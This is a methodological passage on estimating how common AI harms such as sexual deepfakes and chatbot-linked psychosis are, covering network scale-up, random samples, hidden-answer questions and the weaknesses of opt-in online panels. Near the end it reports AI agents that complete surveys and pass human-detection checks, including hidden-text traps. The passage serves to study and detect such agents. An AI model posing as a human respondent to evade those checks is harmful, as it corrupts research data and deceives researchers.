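A survey of an AI system's users would normally miss non-users whom the system harms, but asking users about people they know can help researchers learn about those non-users. Feehan and Cobb (2019) used this approach in *Using an online sample to estimate the size of an offline population*. They surveyed about 15,000 Facebook users in Brazil, Colombia, Great Britain, Indonesia and the United States to estimate how many adults used the internet, including adults who were not on Facebook.

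Feehan and Cobb asked half the respondents how many people they had shared food or drink with the day before, and the other half how many they had spoken to face to face. Each respondent then described the first three people who came to mind, including whether they used the internet. To estimate visibility, Feehan and Cobb assumed that internet users shared meals with Facebook users as often as Facebook users did with one another. The results were within the range of other estimates for the United States, equal to or slightly below those for Great Britain, and somewhat higher than the one for Brazil.

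They also checked whether the answers were consistent with each other. For instance, men's reports of meals with women should add up to the same number as women's reports of meals with men. Reports about meals were more consistent than reports about conversations in every country except Indonesia, probably because people remember meals more reliably. But respondents had shared a meal with only four to eight people on average, depending on the country, compared with 11 to 13 for conversations.

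A company could use the same design to ask its chatbot's users about harms to people who don't use it, such as a parent who lost money to a cloned voice. It would work less well than it did for internet use, which is common and which few people hide. By Josephs and colleagues' formula, measuring a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000 would require about 190,000 respondents if each reported on five people they had eaten with. A wider definition of knowing someone would reduce that number, but respondents would know less about each person. The survey would still miss people who have no contact with any user.

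### When a whole school knows one victim

Many surveys ask only whether respondents know a victim. The share who say yes doesn't measure prevalence, though readers may take it that way. Suppose there are 20 schools with 500 pupils each. If one pupil at each of two schools appears in a fabricated sexual image and everyone at both schools finds out, about 1,000 of the 10,000 pupils know a victim. The number is about the same if 200 pupils appear in such images and each confides in five friends who know of no other victim.

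| | Two public cases | 200 secret cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who know about each victim | 499 | 5 |
| Pupils who know a victim | 998 | 1,000 |
| Share who know a victim | 10% | 10% |
| Prevalence | 0.02% | 2% |

The share who know a victim is the same in both versions, although one has 100 times as many victims. If pupils know everyone at their own school, the basic scale-up formula gives two victims for both, because it does not adjust for secrecy. The generalized formula gives the correct totals of 2 (998 ÷ 499) and 200 (1,000 ÷ 5).

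Real surveys have the same ambiguity. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, surveyed students and teachers about the 2023–24 school year. Forty per cent of students and 29 per cent of teachers had heard of a deepfake of someone associated with their school (CDT 2024). The person could be a teacher, a coach or a parent, and the deepfake did not have to be sexual. Government Technology reports that 15 per cent of students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone from their school. These figures do not measure how many people were depicted.

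Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports that 10 per cent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 personally know a victim, while 6 per cent say they have been one. Banerji's *More Teens Than You Think Have Been 'Deepfake' Targets* (2025) explains that the often-quoted figure of 1 in 8 who know a victim includes people up to the age of 20. At the rates for teenagers aged 13 to 17, a group of 100 would include six victims and ten people who know a victim. If those ten each know one, an average of fewer than two other teenagers know about each victim. Either most victims tell hardly anyone, or teenagers understood the two questions differently.

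The results also depend on which relationships the question covers and how it is worded. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 13.7 per cent of respondents had seen "reality-distorting effects" from AI in a close friend or partner. Nearly 60 per cent knew someone with a deeply concerning chatbot experience when relatives, co-workers, acquaintances and online contacts were included. If respondents had five close friends or partners on average, the 13.7 per cent figure would imply that about 3 per cent of those people were affected, more than 200 times Alexander's rate. Asking about "reality-distorting effects" instead of psychosis probably explains more of this gap than any difference between the two groups of respondents.

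Some questions also combine what respondents did with what people they know did. CSBA's *New survey highlights teen struggles with AI-generated sexually explicit material* reports that 18 per cent of teenagers had made AI pornography or knew someone who had. Only 11 per cent of boys and 4 per cent of girls had made it themselves, so more than half of the 18 per cent presumably only knew someone who had. To make such answers usable, a survey would have to ask respondents about themselves separately, then ask how many other people in a defined group of acquaintances had done it during a stated period.

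## Asking a random sample about its own experience

Researchers can ask people directly whether an AI system has harmed them, rather than rely on what friends have noticed. They can estimate prevalence from the answers if the respondents form a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. A survey agency might pick addresses at random from a postal list, then one adult at random at each address. Adults in larger households have a smaller chance of selection, so the agency gives their answers more weight.

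Because the agency selects people at random, the sample should resemble the population even in ways nobody thought to measure, such as shyness or a habit of talking to chatbots at night. The agency can also calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be by chance. Both advantages weaken when many of the people selected refuse to take part, since those who refuse may differ from those who agree.

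### How many respondents a rare harm requires

Suppose a share p of the population has suffered a harm, and researchers want 95 per cent confidence that their estimate will fall within a fraction r of the true share. The number of people they need in a simple random sample is

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × r²)

If they want to be within a fifth of the true share, r is 0.2:

| True prevalence | Respondents needed | Cases they would expect to find |
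|---|---|---|
| 10% | 864 | 86 |
| 2% | 4,706 | 94 |
| 0.1% | 95,944 | 96 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 960,304 | 96 |

Precision depends on the number of cases found, and researchers need about 96 cases for any rare harm. The size of the country hardly matters, so a survey in Denmark needs about as many respondents as one in the United States. Household surveys usually need more respondents than the formula gives, because interviewers visit clusters of nearby addresses to save on travel, and neighbours tend to resemble one another.

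If a harm affects 2 per cent of people, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 victims, and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1.1 to 2.9 per cent. For a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000, about nine in ten such samples would include no victims. Researchers who found none could conclude only that the prevalence was probably below 0.3 per cent, which is 30 times the true figure.

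### Surveys of sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes seem to be common enough for direct surveys to measure. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) provides an early baseline. In May and June 2023, the polling company YouGov gave an online questionnaire to 16,693 adults in ten countries. YouGov drew them from its own panels and used quotas for age, gender and region, so they were not a probability sample.

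Respondents were asked whether anyone had made, shared or threatened to share sexual images of them since they turned 18. Those who mentioned digitally altered images then said whether the content was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. Based on these answers, 2.2 per cent of all respondents counted as victims, and 1.2 per cent reported that someone had made a deepfake video of them.

The figure for deepfake videos leaves out all altered photographs, including those made with AI. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) used the broader first question from the same survey and found that 8.0 per cent of respondents said someone had digitally altered an image of them to make it nude or sexual, nearly seven times the share with a deepfake video. But this figure also includes photographs edited by hand, perhaps decades ago,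 so neither figure measures how many people have had such images made of them with AI.

The survey closest to a probability sample is in *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), by UNICEF Innocenti, the research office of the UN children's agency. It covered about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of nine countries in 2024 and 2025, as the second round of a project called Disrupting Harm. *Disrupting Harm* (2023) describes the first round's samples as random. Both rounds were household surveys, and UNICEF says the second was designed to cover between 91 and 100 per cent of each country.

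The children said how often this had happened to them in the past year: "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me". Any answer other than "never" counted as a yes. The average across the nine countries was 2.0 per cent, ranging from 0.4 per cent in Montenegro to 4.3 per cent in North Macedonia. UNICEF Innocenti estimates that this is 1.1 million children. UNICEF's announcement in February 2026 gave a figure of at least 1.2 million, but that covered 11 countries.

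Each country's share of that total is estimated from very few children. Pakistan's 1.2 per cent is about 12 children in a sample of 1,000, who represent 280,000. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 145,000 to 490,000. The survey also excluded children who don't use the internet, although anybody with a photograph of such a child could make a fake image of them.

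Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 online in March and April 2026. They filled quotas from an online panel, so this was not a probability sample, though they call the survey nationally representative. Of the respondents, 6.4 per cent said someone had ever used the internet or a phone to share sexual images of them without consent. When asked "Did any of these incidents involve the use of any AI?", 26 per cent of that group said yes, which is about 1.7 per cent of the whole sample.

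Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI-facilitated abuse disproportionately targeted boys. Of the boys whose images someone had shared, 37.5 per cent said AI was involved, compared with 19.7 per cent of the girls. But fewer boys than girls had experienced such sharing (5.0 against 7.5 per cent). The AI cases therefore come to about 1.9 per cent of all the boys surveyed and 1.5 per cent of all the girls, or roughly 18 boys and 13 girls, a difference that chance could easily produce. Adding online sexual requests from adults widens the gap to 2.8 against 1.7 per cent, which is still too small to rule out chance.

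Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026) reports that 4 per cent of US teenagers said someone had made deepfake nudes of them. The figure comes from a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 children aged 9 to 17. Thorn's announcement does not give the recruitment method or the wording of the question.

These results look similar, but each survey counted different events over a different period:

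| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | Adults, ten countries | Deepfake sexual video made, shared or threatened | Since age 18 | 2.2% |
| Umbach and colleagues | The same adults | Any digitally altered sexual image made | Since age 18 | 8.0% |
| UNICEF Innocenti | Internet users aged 12–17, nine countries | AI sexual image or video made | Past year | 2.0% |
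| Cubitt and colleagues | Australians aged 16–18 | Sexual image shared, with AI involved | Before age 18 | 1.7% |
| Thorn | US teenagers | Deepfake nude made | Not given | 4% |

### A poll on chatbots and psychosis

People answering surveys about chatbot harm often have to judge their own mental health and what caused it, rather than report an event as in deepfake surveys. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports a poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, which the research company Censuswide ran for the charity between 27 October and 3 November 2025. Thirty-seven per cent had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, and 11 per cent of those users said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or delusions.

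That is about 80 people, or 4 per cent of everyone polled. The same rate across the UK would mean more than two million people, and it is over 300 times the rate that Scott Alexander's readers reported among people close to them. England's Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey, which samples households at random and uses clinical interviews, has found that under 1 per cent of adults have a psychotic disorder from any cause. Isolated symptoms are more common than disorders, but a rate of 4 per cent from chatbots alone is hard to believe.

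Sampling error can't explain the result, since it would move the 11 per cent by only two or three points. The announcement calls the sample nationally representative but doesn't say how Censuswide recruited it. Commercial polls usually draw on panels that people choose to join. The announcement also omits the questions. If respondents picked from a list of possible effects, some may have chosen psychosis to describe a spell of confusion or suspicion.

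The other harms had nearly the same rates. Eleven per cent reported receiving harmful information about suicide, 9 per cent said chatbot use had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and 11 per cent felt more anxious or depressed. Anxiety should be much more common than psychosis, so perhaps one group of respondents ticked every box. A table of how many people chose each combination of answers would help test this.

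The 11 per cent is best read as the share of these users who believe, or at least reported, that a chatbot had worsened something they would call psychosis. It combines first episodes with flare-ups of an existing illness, and people who are still deluded would probably answer no. A clinician could interview the 80 or so people who said yes, and some who said no, to find out how many had psychotic symptoms and when those symptoms began. The poll's positive findings need the same caution, including the 20 per cent of users who said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis.

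### Why answers can be wrong

**Definitions.** Small changes in what a survey counts can alter its result by more than sampling error does. *Technology mediation in child sexual exploitation and abuse in Africa and Asia* (Ghai, Vuorre and colleagues, 2026) used the first round of Disrupting Harm, from 2020 and 2021, to estimate that 29 per cent of internet-using children in the Philippines had experienced sexual abuse or exploitation through technology. UNICEF Innocenti's figure from the same round is 42.5 per cent. Ghai and colleagues counted only incidents that children said took place on social media or in an online game, whereas UNICEF Innocenti applied that restriction to only three of its seven questions.

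Victims may also feel that an event did them no harm. In the ten-country survey, men were more likely than women to report that someone had made an altered sexual image of them (9.4 against 6.6 per cent). But among victims of any kind of image abuse, men were more likely to find it funny or flattering, and women reported more damage to their mental health.

**Misdated events.** People often remember an upsetting event as more recent than it was. If 2 per cent of people suffer a harm each year, and respondents asked about the past 12 months also include events from the three months before that, the survey's estimate will be 2.5 per cent. Forgetting lowers the estimate, especially when the survey covers a long period. Interviewers for the US National Crime Victimization Survey return to the same households every six months, so they can check whether a respondent reported the same incident last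 time. A one-off survey can instead ask about events since a memorable date, such as the start of the school year.

Shame can lead people to keep a harm secret, but surveys still reach some of them. In Ghai and colleagues' analysis, 51 per cent of the affected children had told nobody. In the ten-country survey, about 31 per cent of victims had neither reported nor disclosed the abuse. These people would be missing from any collection of reports, but they were willing to answer a questionnaire. Surveys still miss people who hide the abuse from researchers too.

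Willingness to answer also varies between places. UNICEF Innocenti warns against ranking countries by its results, because a country's figure may be high partly because children there recognise abuse and feel able to mention it. Privacy helps people answer, and Cubitt and colleagues chose an online questionnaire partly because it involved no interviewer.

**Victims who don't know.** UNICEF Innocenti notes that children may be unaware of fake images of themselves, so its figures may be too low. If only a third of the children depicted knew, a reported rate of 2 per cent would mean a true rate of 6 per cent, but nobody knows the actual fraction. Victims may also not know that AI was used. Cubitt and colleagues point out that a teenager will probably recognise an altered picture of themselves but may not notice that an adult has used AI to sound younger. They counted everyone who answered "don't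 know" as a case without AI, which makes their estimates conservative. A second estimate that counted all those people as AI cases would show how much this choice affects the results.

### Questions that hide each person's answer

When shame is the main problem, researchers can ask in a way that conceals what any one person has said. In a list experiment, they divide respondents at random into two groups. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I moved house last year", and says only how many are true. The other reads the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "Someone has made a fake sexual image of me". The estimated prevalence is

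p = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

If the averages are 2.02 and 2.00, the estimate is 2 per cent. But this estimate is imprecise, because people's counts vary widely for reasons unrelated to the harm. If each harmless statement is true of half the population, independently of the others, a list experiment with 2,000 respondents has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Measuring a 2 per cent harm to within a fifth of its value would take about 960,000 respondents, roughly 200 times as many as a direct question. Statements that nearly everyone answers alike would reduce this number, but anyone for whom all four are true would reveal the harm by reporting a count of five.

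Randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, uses a device such as a die. In one later version, respondents roll it where the interviewer can't see. They say "yes" if it shows 1 and "no" if it shows 6, whatever the truth, and answer honestly on any other number. If λ is the share who say yes, the prevalence is

p = (λ − 1/6) ÷ (2/3)

In a sample of 1,000, 180 yeses would give an estimate of 2 per cent. About 167 of those yeses would come from people who had to say yes because they rolled a 1, so nobody can tell which respondents were harmed. Measuring a 2 per cent harm to within a fifth of its value takes about 80,000 respondents, 17 times as many as a direct question would need. The estimate also depends on respondents following the rule. If ten people who roll a 1 are unwilling to say yes, it falls from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

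Randomized response requires far fewer extra respondents when the secret is common. If 20 per cent of a chatbot's heavy users were hiding their dependence on it, researchers would need to survey about 1,130 heavy users with this method, compared with 384 using a direct question. The larger sample could be worthwhile if many would otherwise lie. But researchers couldn't identify the people affected and ask them what the chatbot did.

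### Finding more cases for the same money

**Screening an existing panel.** Some survey organisations keep large panels of people recruited through random samples of addresses. The biggest in the United States have around 60,000 members. If every member of such a panel answered one short question, researchers should find about 1,200 victims of a harm that affects 2 per cent of people, and could then interview them at greater length. For a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000, they should find only about six.

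Some victims will answer no to a short question, so researchers should also interview a random selection of the people who answered no. Suppose they interview 500 of these 58,800 people and find that one was a victim. That person represents about 118 people, which would raise the estimated total by a tenth. The estimate would also become much less certain, because it would depend so heavily on one interview.

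**Oversampling exposed groups.** Researchers can interview more people from groups at high risk and then give each of their answers less weight. For example, heavy chatbot users might be 5 per cent of adults, and 1 in 100 of them might suffer some harm, compared with 1 in 10,000 other adults. A simple random sample of 10,000 adults would then include about six victims, and the margin of error would be 80 per cent of the estimate either way. If half the sample were heavy users, it would include about 50 victims. The margin would still be about 50 per cent, because each victim among the other adults would count as much as 19 victims among heavy users.

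Researchers also need a way to find the exposed group. For wrongful arrests, they could sample arrest files instead of interviewing the public, drawing the files from police forces that use face recognition. The files would have to record whether the software supplied the lead.

Questions about AI harms could be added to large government surveys, which already have random samples and experience with sensitive subjects. The Crime Survey for England and Wales interviews around 30,000 adults a year. If they were a simple random sample, the survey could estimate a harm that affects 2 per cent of adults with a margin of error of about 8 per cent of the estimate. The US National Crime Victimization Survey covers more than 200,000 people a year, but a sample of that size would include only about 20 victims of a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000. The margin of error would then be about 44 per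 cent of the estimate.

A health survey with clinical interviews could ask people who have psychotic symptoms about their chatbot use, so respondents wouldn't have to diagnose themselves. But these surveys have little room for new questions, which can take a year or more to test and approve. Household surveys also usually leave out people in prisons and hospitals, so they would miss some of those who were wrongly arrested or are severely ill.

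## Samples recruited through online platforms

Adding a question to a government survey can take a year or more, so researchers who want answers sooner usually recruit people online. They normally get an opt-in sample of people who chose to join a panel, a task site or a single survey. Such samples are fast and cheap to collect. Buck and Maheux, in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 for $4 each. But nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in the sample, so the usual margin of error does not show how far off the estimate may be.

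### How the platforms recruit, and whom they miss

Prolific is a company with a pool of people who have signed up to take part in paid research. A researcher posts a study, sets conditions such as age and country, and accepts eligible people as they respond. The time of day also affects who takes part. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They posted the study during the British morning, and 71 per cent of respondents lived in the UK, although only about a third of the three countries' active workers live there.

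Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, is a marketplace for small online tasks, including surveys. Researchers once relied on it heavily, but many have moved to sites with better quality controls, and MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Commercial opt-in panels find members through banner adverts, email lists and self-enrolment, and give them a small reward for each survey.

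Researchers can also post or advertise a survey on social media. *Generative AI use before medical visits* describes a Polish survey that was posted on 15 Instagram accounts and then shared by 101 more. The researchers could not tell how many people saw the invitation. The survey's title mentioned a chatbot consultation, which may have attracted people with something to say about one. An open link can also attract fraud. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that was expected to draw about 60 responses and received 32 in three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

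All these methods miss people who are offline or have no interest in online surveys. Only 17 per cent of the Prolific workers whom Sehgal and colleagues surveyed were 55 or older, although that age group makes up more than a third of adults in each of the three countries. The sample is therefore unlikely to include a pensioner who lost money to a voice-cloning scam or someone in hospital with psychosis.

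Heavy users of AI are probably over-represented. Of the 2,500 workers who answered the main survey in July 2026, 500 answered a follow-up in September, and about 63 per cent of those 500 used ChatGPT at least weekly. Suppose that only 30 per cent of all adults do, and that a harm affects 1 in 100 weekly users and nobody else. The true prevalence among adults would be 0.3 per cent, but the estimate from a Prolific survey would be about 0.63 per cent, even if everyone answered honestly.

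### How careless answers swamp rare harms

Not everyone does answer honestly. Some people click through surveys as fast as they can to collect the reward. Suppose a harm affects 0.1 per cent of people, and 3 per cent of respondents choose yes or no at random. In a survey of 10,000 people, the 9,700 careful respondents include about 10 who were harmed. The other 300 produce about 150 yeses. The survey would put the prevalence at 1.6 per cent, and some 94 per cent of the yeses would be false. The same carelessness does little damage when a harm is common:

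| True prevalence | Survey finds | Yeses from people answering at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.2% | 13% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 99% |

False noes cannot balance this out, because a rare harm leaves so few people who could wrongly answer no.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has tested how often such answers occur. Its *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes an experiment in which 12 per cent of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew also repeated a question from an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of US adults under 30 had agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. On Pew's own panel, which it recruits by random sampling of addresses, 3 per cent of that age group agreed.

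Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports a later Pew test, an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults in November 2024. It included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no:

- 6 per cent used Fizzypress, a social media site that Pew had made up.
- 9 per cent had received payments in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920.
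- 10 per cent had visited the International Space Station.
- 8 per cent had served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were ever built.

18 per cent of respondents answered yes to at least one. Many of the same people would presumably give a false yes to a question about a rare AI harm.

This makes Mental Health UK's poll look even weaker. In that poll, 4 per cent of respondents blamed a chatbot for psychotic symptoms, while a larger share of respondents in the other survey claimed to have been in space. The two surveys may have recruited people differently, so the comparison is not conclusive, but careless answers alone could have produced a result of that size.

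People who say yes to everything can also create false links between questions. Buck and Maheux divided 846 young AI users by their score on a 21-item questionnaire about psychosis risk. The high-scoring group agreed far more often with statements such as "AI is being used by others to harm me". But anyone who said yes to all 21 items would score at least 21, above the cutoff of 20 for elevated risk. If 25 people (3 per cent) said yes to everything, they would all be in the elevated-risk group of 241, and would make up most of the 32 members who agreed with the group's least popular statement. Buck and Maheux had removed 44 participants who failed attention checks, so the real number may well be smaller than 25.

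Trap questions help to remove careless respondents. Someone who answers at random has only a 1 in 16 chance of saying no to all four. In the example of 10,000 people, about 19 of the 300 random answerers would get through, and about nine of them would report the harm. False reports would then roughly equal true ones, which is a great improvement but still doubles the estimate.

Real careless respondents are harder to catch because they don't all answer at random. Mercer found that 7 per cent of the opt-in sample said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes-or-no questions, and that removing everyone caught by a trap cut this to 1 per cent. But respondents also tended to choose the first answer on the screen. Removing the people caught by traps only reduced that effect from an average of 7 percentage points to 3, so many inattentive people probably remained.

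Pew made its data worse when it kept only the respondents whose name and address matched a voter register. The share who answered yes to nearly every question rose from 7 to 12 per cent, because many careful respondents had refused to identify themselves and some careless ones had given details that matched, though perhaps not their own. People with an embarrassing harm to report would have even more reason to refuse.

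### Why more volunteers may not help

Even if every answer were true, a huge opt-in sample could be far less accurate than a small random one. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng wrote the error of a sample average as

error = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

where n is the size of the sample and N is the size of the population. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much people differ in the thing being studied. The correlation, ρ, is calculated across the whole population and shows how closely having the trait goes with ending up in the sample. The formula is an identity, so it holds exactly for any sample, however the researchers recruited it.

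In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 0.00006 for a population of 250 million. Suppose instead that 250,000 people volunteer and the correlation between being harmed and responding is 0.005, which most researchers would call negligible. The square root is about 31.6, so the error is 0.005 × 31.6, or about 0.16 standard deviations. A random sample of only 40 people would typically have an error about as large.

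If the harm affects 2 per cent of the population, σ is 0.14 and the error is 2.2 percentage points. The survey estimate is then 4.2 per cent, with a nominal margin of error of less than 0.1 points. Response rates of about 2.1 per 1,000 among harmed people and just under 1 per 1,000 among others are enough to produce this error. Recruiting another 250,000 volunteers would leave the estimate at 4.2 per cent if harmed people were still about twice as likely to respond. The survey could also underestimate the harm, for instance if people with delusions about a chatbot avoided surveys.

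Researchers can rarely calculate ρ because they would need to know the true answer. They could for COVID-19 vaccination in the United States because health authorities counted the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three surveys that asked adults whether they had received at least one dose.

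The largest survey, run through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 it overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points, although the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.2 points for a sample that large. The estimate from a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. A poll by Axios and Ipsos was much more accurate with about 1,000 people a week, drawn from a panel recruited by random sampling of addresses. Bradley and colleagues calculated that a survey of 250,000 people could be no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people.

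Facebook invited a random selection of its users, and the Census Bureau drew its sample from a list of addresses, so neither of these large surveys was an ordinary opt-in poll. But only about 1 per cent of the people Facebook invited took part, and 6 to 8 per cent of those the Census Bureau invited. With so few people responding, the samples behaved like groups of volunteers. For most AI harms, there is no official count that would reveal this kind of error in a survey.

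### How many people use AI for mental health?

Even the number of people exposed to a possible harm is hard to establish from such surveys. Bodner, Lim and colleagues reviewed research up to April 2026 in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* and found estimates ranging from 3 to 70 per cent of AI users. Their own best guess was about 27 per cent.

Part of that range comes from mixing different measures. For the 3 per cent figure, the review cites Anthropic's study of its chatbot Claude, which found that 2.9 per cent of conversations were emotional, a share of conversations rather than people. For the 70 per cent figure, it cites a Common Sense Media survey of US teenagers, but the review's own results table lists only 12 per cent of them as using AI for emotional or mental health support.

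Bodner and colleagues also found that the average was 19 per cent in the five polls that verified respondents' identity and 35.8 per cent in 14 that did not, or did not mention doing so. It would be easy to conclude that fake respondents had nearly doubled the figure. But the five verified polls were themselves very different:

| Who answered | Use that counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 107 members of the public aged 16 or over | Therapy | 47% |
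| 428 students at a university in the north-eastern US | Mental health | 5% |
| 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| 1,343 US adults | Mental health or emotional wellbeing | 16% |
| 1,000 adults | Mental health or wellbeing | 15% |

The average of 19 per cent gives each poll equal weight. It would be 12 per cent without the poll of 107 people, and about 14 per cent if each respondent counted equally.

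The other polls include one in which 88 per cent of Indian students turned to AI in times of stress, and another in which 6 per cent of Indonesians used it as a friend. A third covered only US adults with a mental health condition, and its 49 per cent result was a share of those who already used a chatbot. Differences in who answered, what counted as use and whether non-users were included could explain the whole gap between the two averages. Fake respondents may have contributed, but the comparison can't show how much. Pew's experience with the voter register suggests that checking names does not reliably remove fake respondents.

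### The dispute over AI-written answers

Bodner and colleagues warn that AI bots may produce 30 to 50 per cent of responses in online surveys, but the study they cite seems to have measured how many human participants used AI to help with their answers. Zulkey (2024) reports that about a third of the study's participants said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions.

Fear of bots grew in November 2025, when the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent that could complete surveys by itself and pass the usual checks. According to the abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response came from a human. Westwood called this a "potential existential threat" to online surveys.

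In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that completing one survey does not show that an agent can infiltrate a platform. The agent would also need an account, a believable history and some way to avoid checks on its device and its behaviour across many surveys. They also complained that nobody could reproduce the result because Westwood had not released the code. Both points are reasonable, though one of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

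Estimates of the number of agents vary. One study, led by a Prolific employee, found that fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text probably not written by a human. On MTurk, the figure was about 16 per cent of 400 responses. The study's detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) quotes Westwood objecting that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test the detector.

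Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published their tests for detecting AI agents and tried them on 211 people in person. They kept five that people rarely failed and AI agents often did. One was an instruction in transparent text, which an agent reads but a person can't see. Only 2.4 per cent of the in-person group failed any of the five, compared with 6 per cent of respondents on Prolific, 19.6 per cent on a Qualtrics panel and 41 per cent on MTurk. With 200 respondents, the Prolific rate was not clearly different from the in-person rate. Some of the failures probably came from people who pasted in text.

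An AI agent whose designer knew the five tests in advance passed four of them. The designer did not try to evade the fifth, reCAPTCHA, because doing so would have broken web browsers' terms of use. The agent cost $6.23 per survey, while respondents earned $1, so using it to take surveys for pay would have lost money, though that could change if AI gets cheaper.

### What Prolific workers did with ChatGPT

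Sehgal and colleagues studied the more ordinary case of people who consult a chatbot during a survey. They asked 504 of their 2,500 respondents directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3 per cent said yes. The other 1,996 took part in a list experiment, which hides individual answers, and the resulting estimate was 14.2 per cent (95 per cent interval 9.7 to 18.7). The difference could easily be due to chance, so there was no clear sign that people had hidden their use when asked directly.

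The researchers then obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 workers and looked for ChatGPT messages sent while a worker was doing a study. An AI model classified whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer, and its classifications matched a human's on 88 of 100 submissions. Of the 408 workers, 68.4 per cent had used ChatGPT for help at least once, but they had done so in only 7,100 of their 712,930 submissions, or 1 per cent. That rate did not rise between December 2022 and February 2026.

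The 68.4 per cent does not apply to Prolific workers in general, because the 408 came through a series of filters. An earlier study had screened 4,600 people and found 2,884 who used ChatGPT every week and had held an account for at least a month. Of those, 767 completed that study, exported their ChatGPT histories and donated them to researchers. Only 425 of the 767 later shared their Prolific records, and 408 of these had submissions that could be matched. The 408 were also very active, averaging about 1,750 submissions each, so a worker who used ChatGPT on one submission in a thousand would probably be counted in the 68.4 per cent.

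Selection for weekly use can't explain the whole gap. Even if all weekly users resembled the donors and nobody else had ever used AI for a study, about 43 per cent of workers would have used it for one, three times the list experiment's estimate. Some respondents may have forgotten a single use years ago, which a list experiment can't correct because it only protects people who want to hide something they remember. Others may have thought a single use too trivial to mention.

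The 1 per cent figure is biased in both directions. Weekly ChatGPT users probably seek more help than other workers, which would make it too high. But 76.5 per cent of the donors also used other chatbots, and Sehgal and colleagues did not see those conversations. Just 21 workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions they did see. The platform did little to discourage AI use. The researchers running the study paid in all 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision had been made.

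AI help on 1 per cent of submissions would hardly matter for most surveys, but it could distort an estimate of a harm that affects 0.1 per cent of people if the chatbot's answers included many false yeses. Careless respondents look like the larger problem at present, since Pew's traps caught 18 per cent of its opt-in sample. However, Pew recruited from a different source, and Prolific's share of careless respondents may be much lower.

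### What opt-in samples are still good for

Opt-in samples are much better for experiments than for estimating prevalence. Suppose researchers randomly assign Prolific workers to one of two versions of a chatbot, and the share who feel dependent on it is 10 percentage points higher in one group as a result. Both groups come from Prolific, so the platform's unusual membership does not bias the comparison, although the effect may differ in other people. If 3 per cent of each group answer at random, the gap shrinks only to 9.7 points, whereas the same rate of random answers multiplied the estimate of a rare harm by 16.

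Samples recruited online are also useful for testing questions before a more expensive random survey. Among Buck and Maheux's participants at low risk of psychosis, 14.7 per cent agreed that AI systems are "an attempt by powerful people to control the world". Their agreement could reflect a delusion or a political opinion. Asking people to explain their answers would show which, and researchers could then reword the statement.

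Researchers can also use opt-in samples to discover kinds of harm that nobody had thought to ask about, because a single credible account is enough to show that a harm occurs. Prolific lets researchers contact participants again without learning their names, whereas the Human Line Project's anonymised reports gave them no way to follow up. In the survey of 10,000 people, interviewing all 160 who said yes might identify the ten or so who had really been harmed. Researchers could then ask them which chatbot they had used, how the trouble began and whether they had told anyone.

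## Weighting and modelling to correct unrepresentative samples

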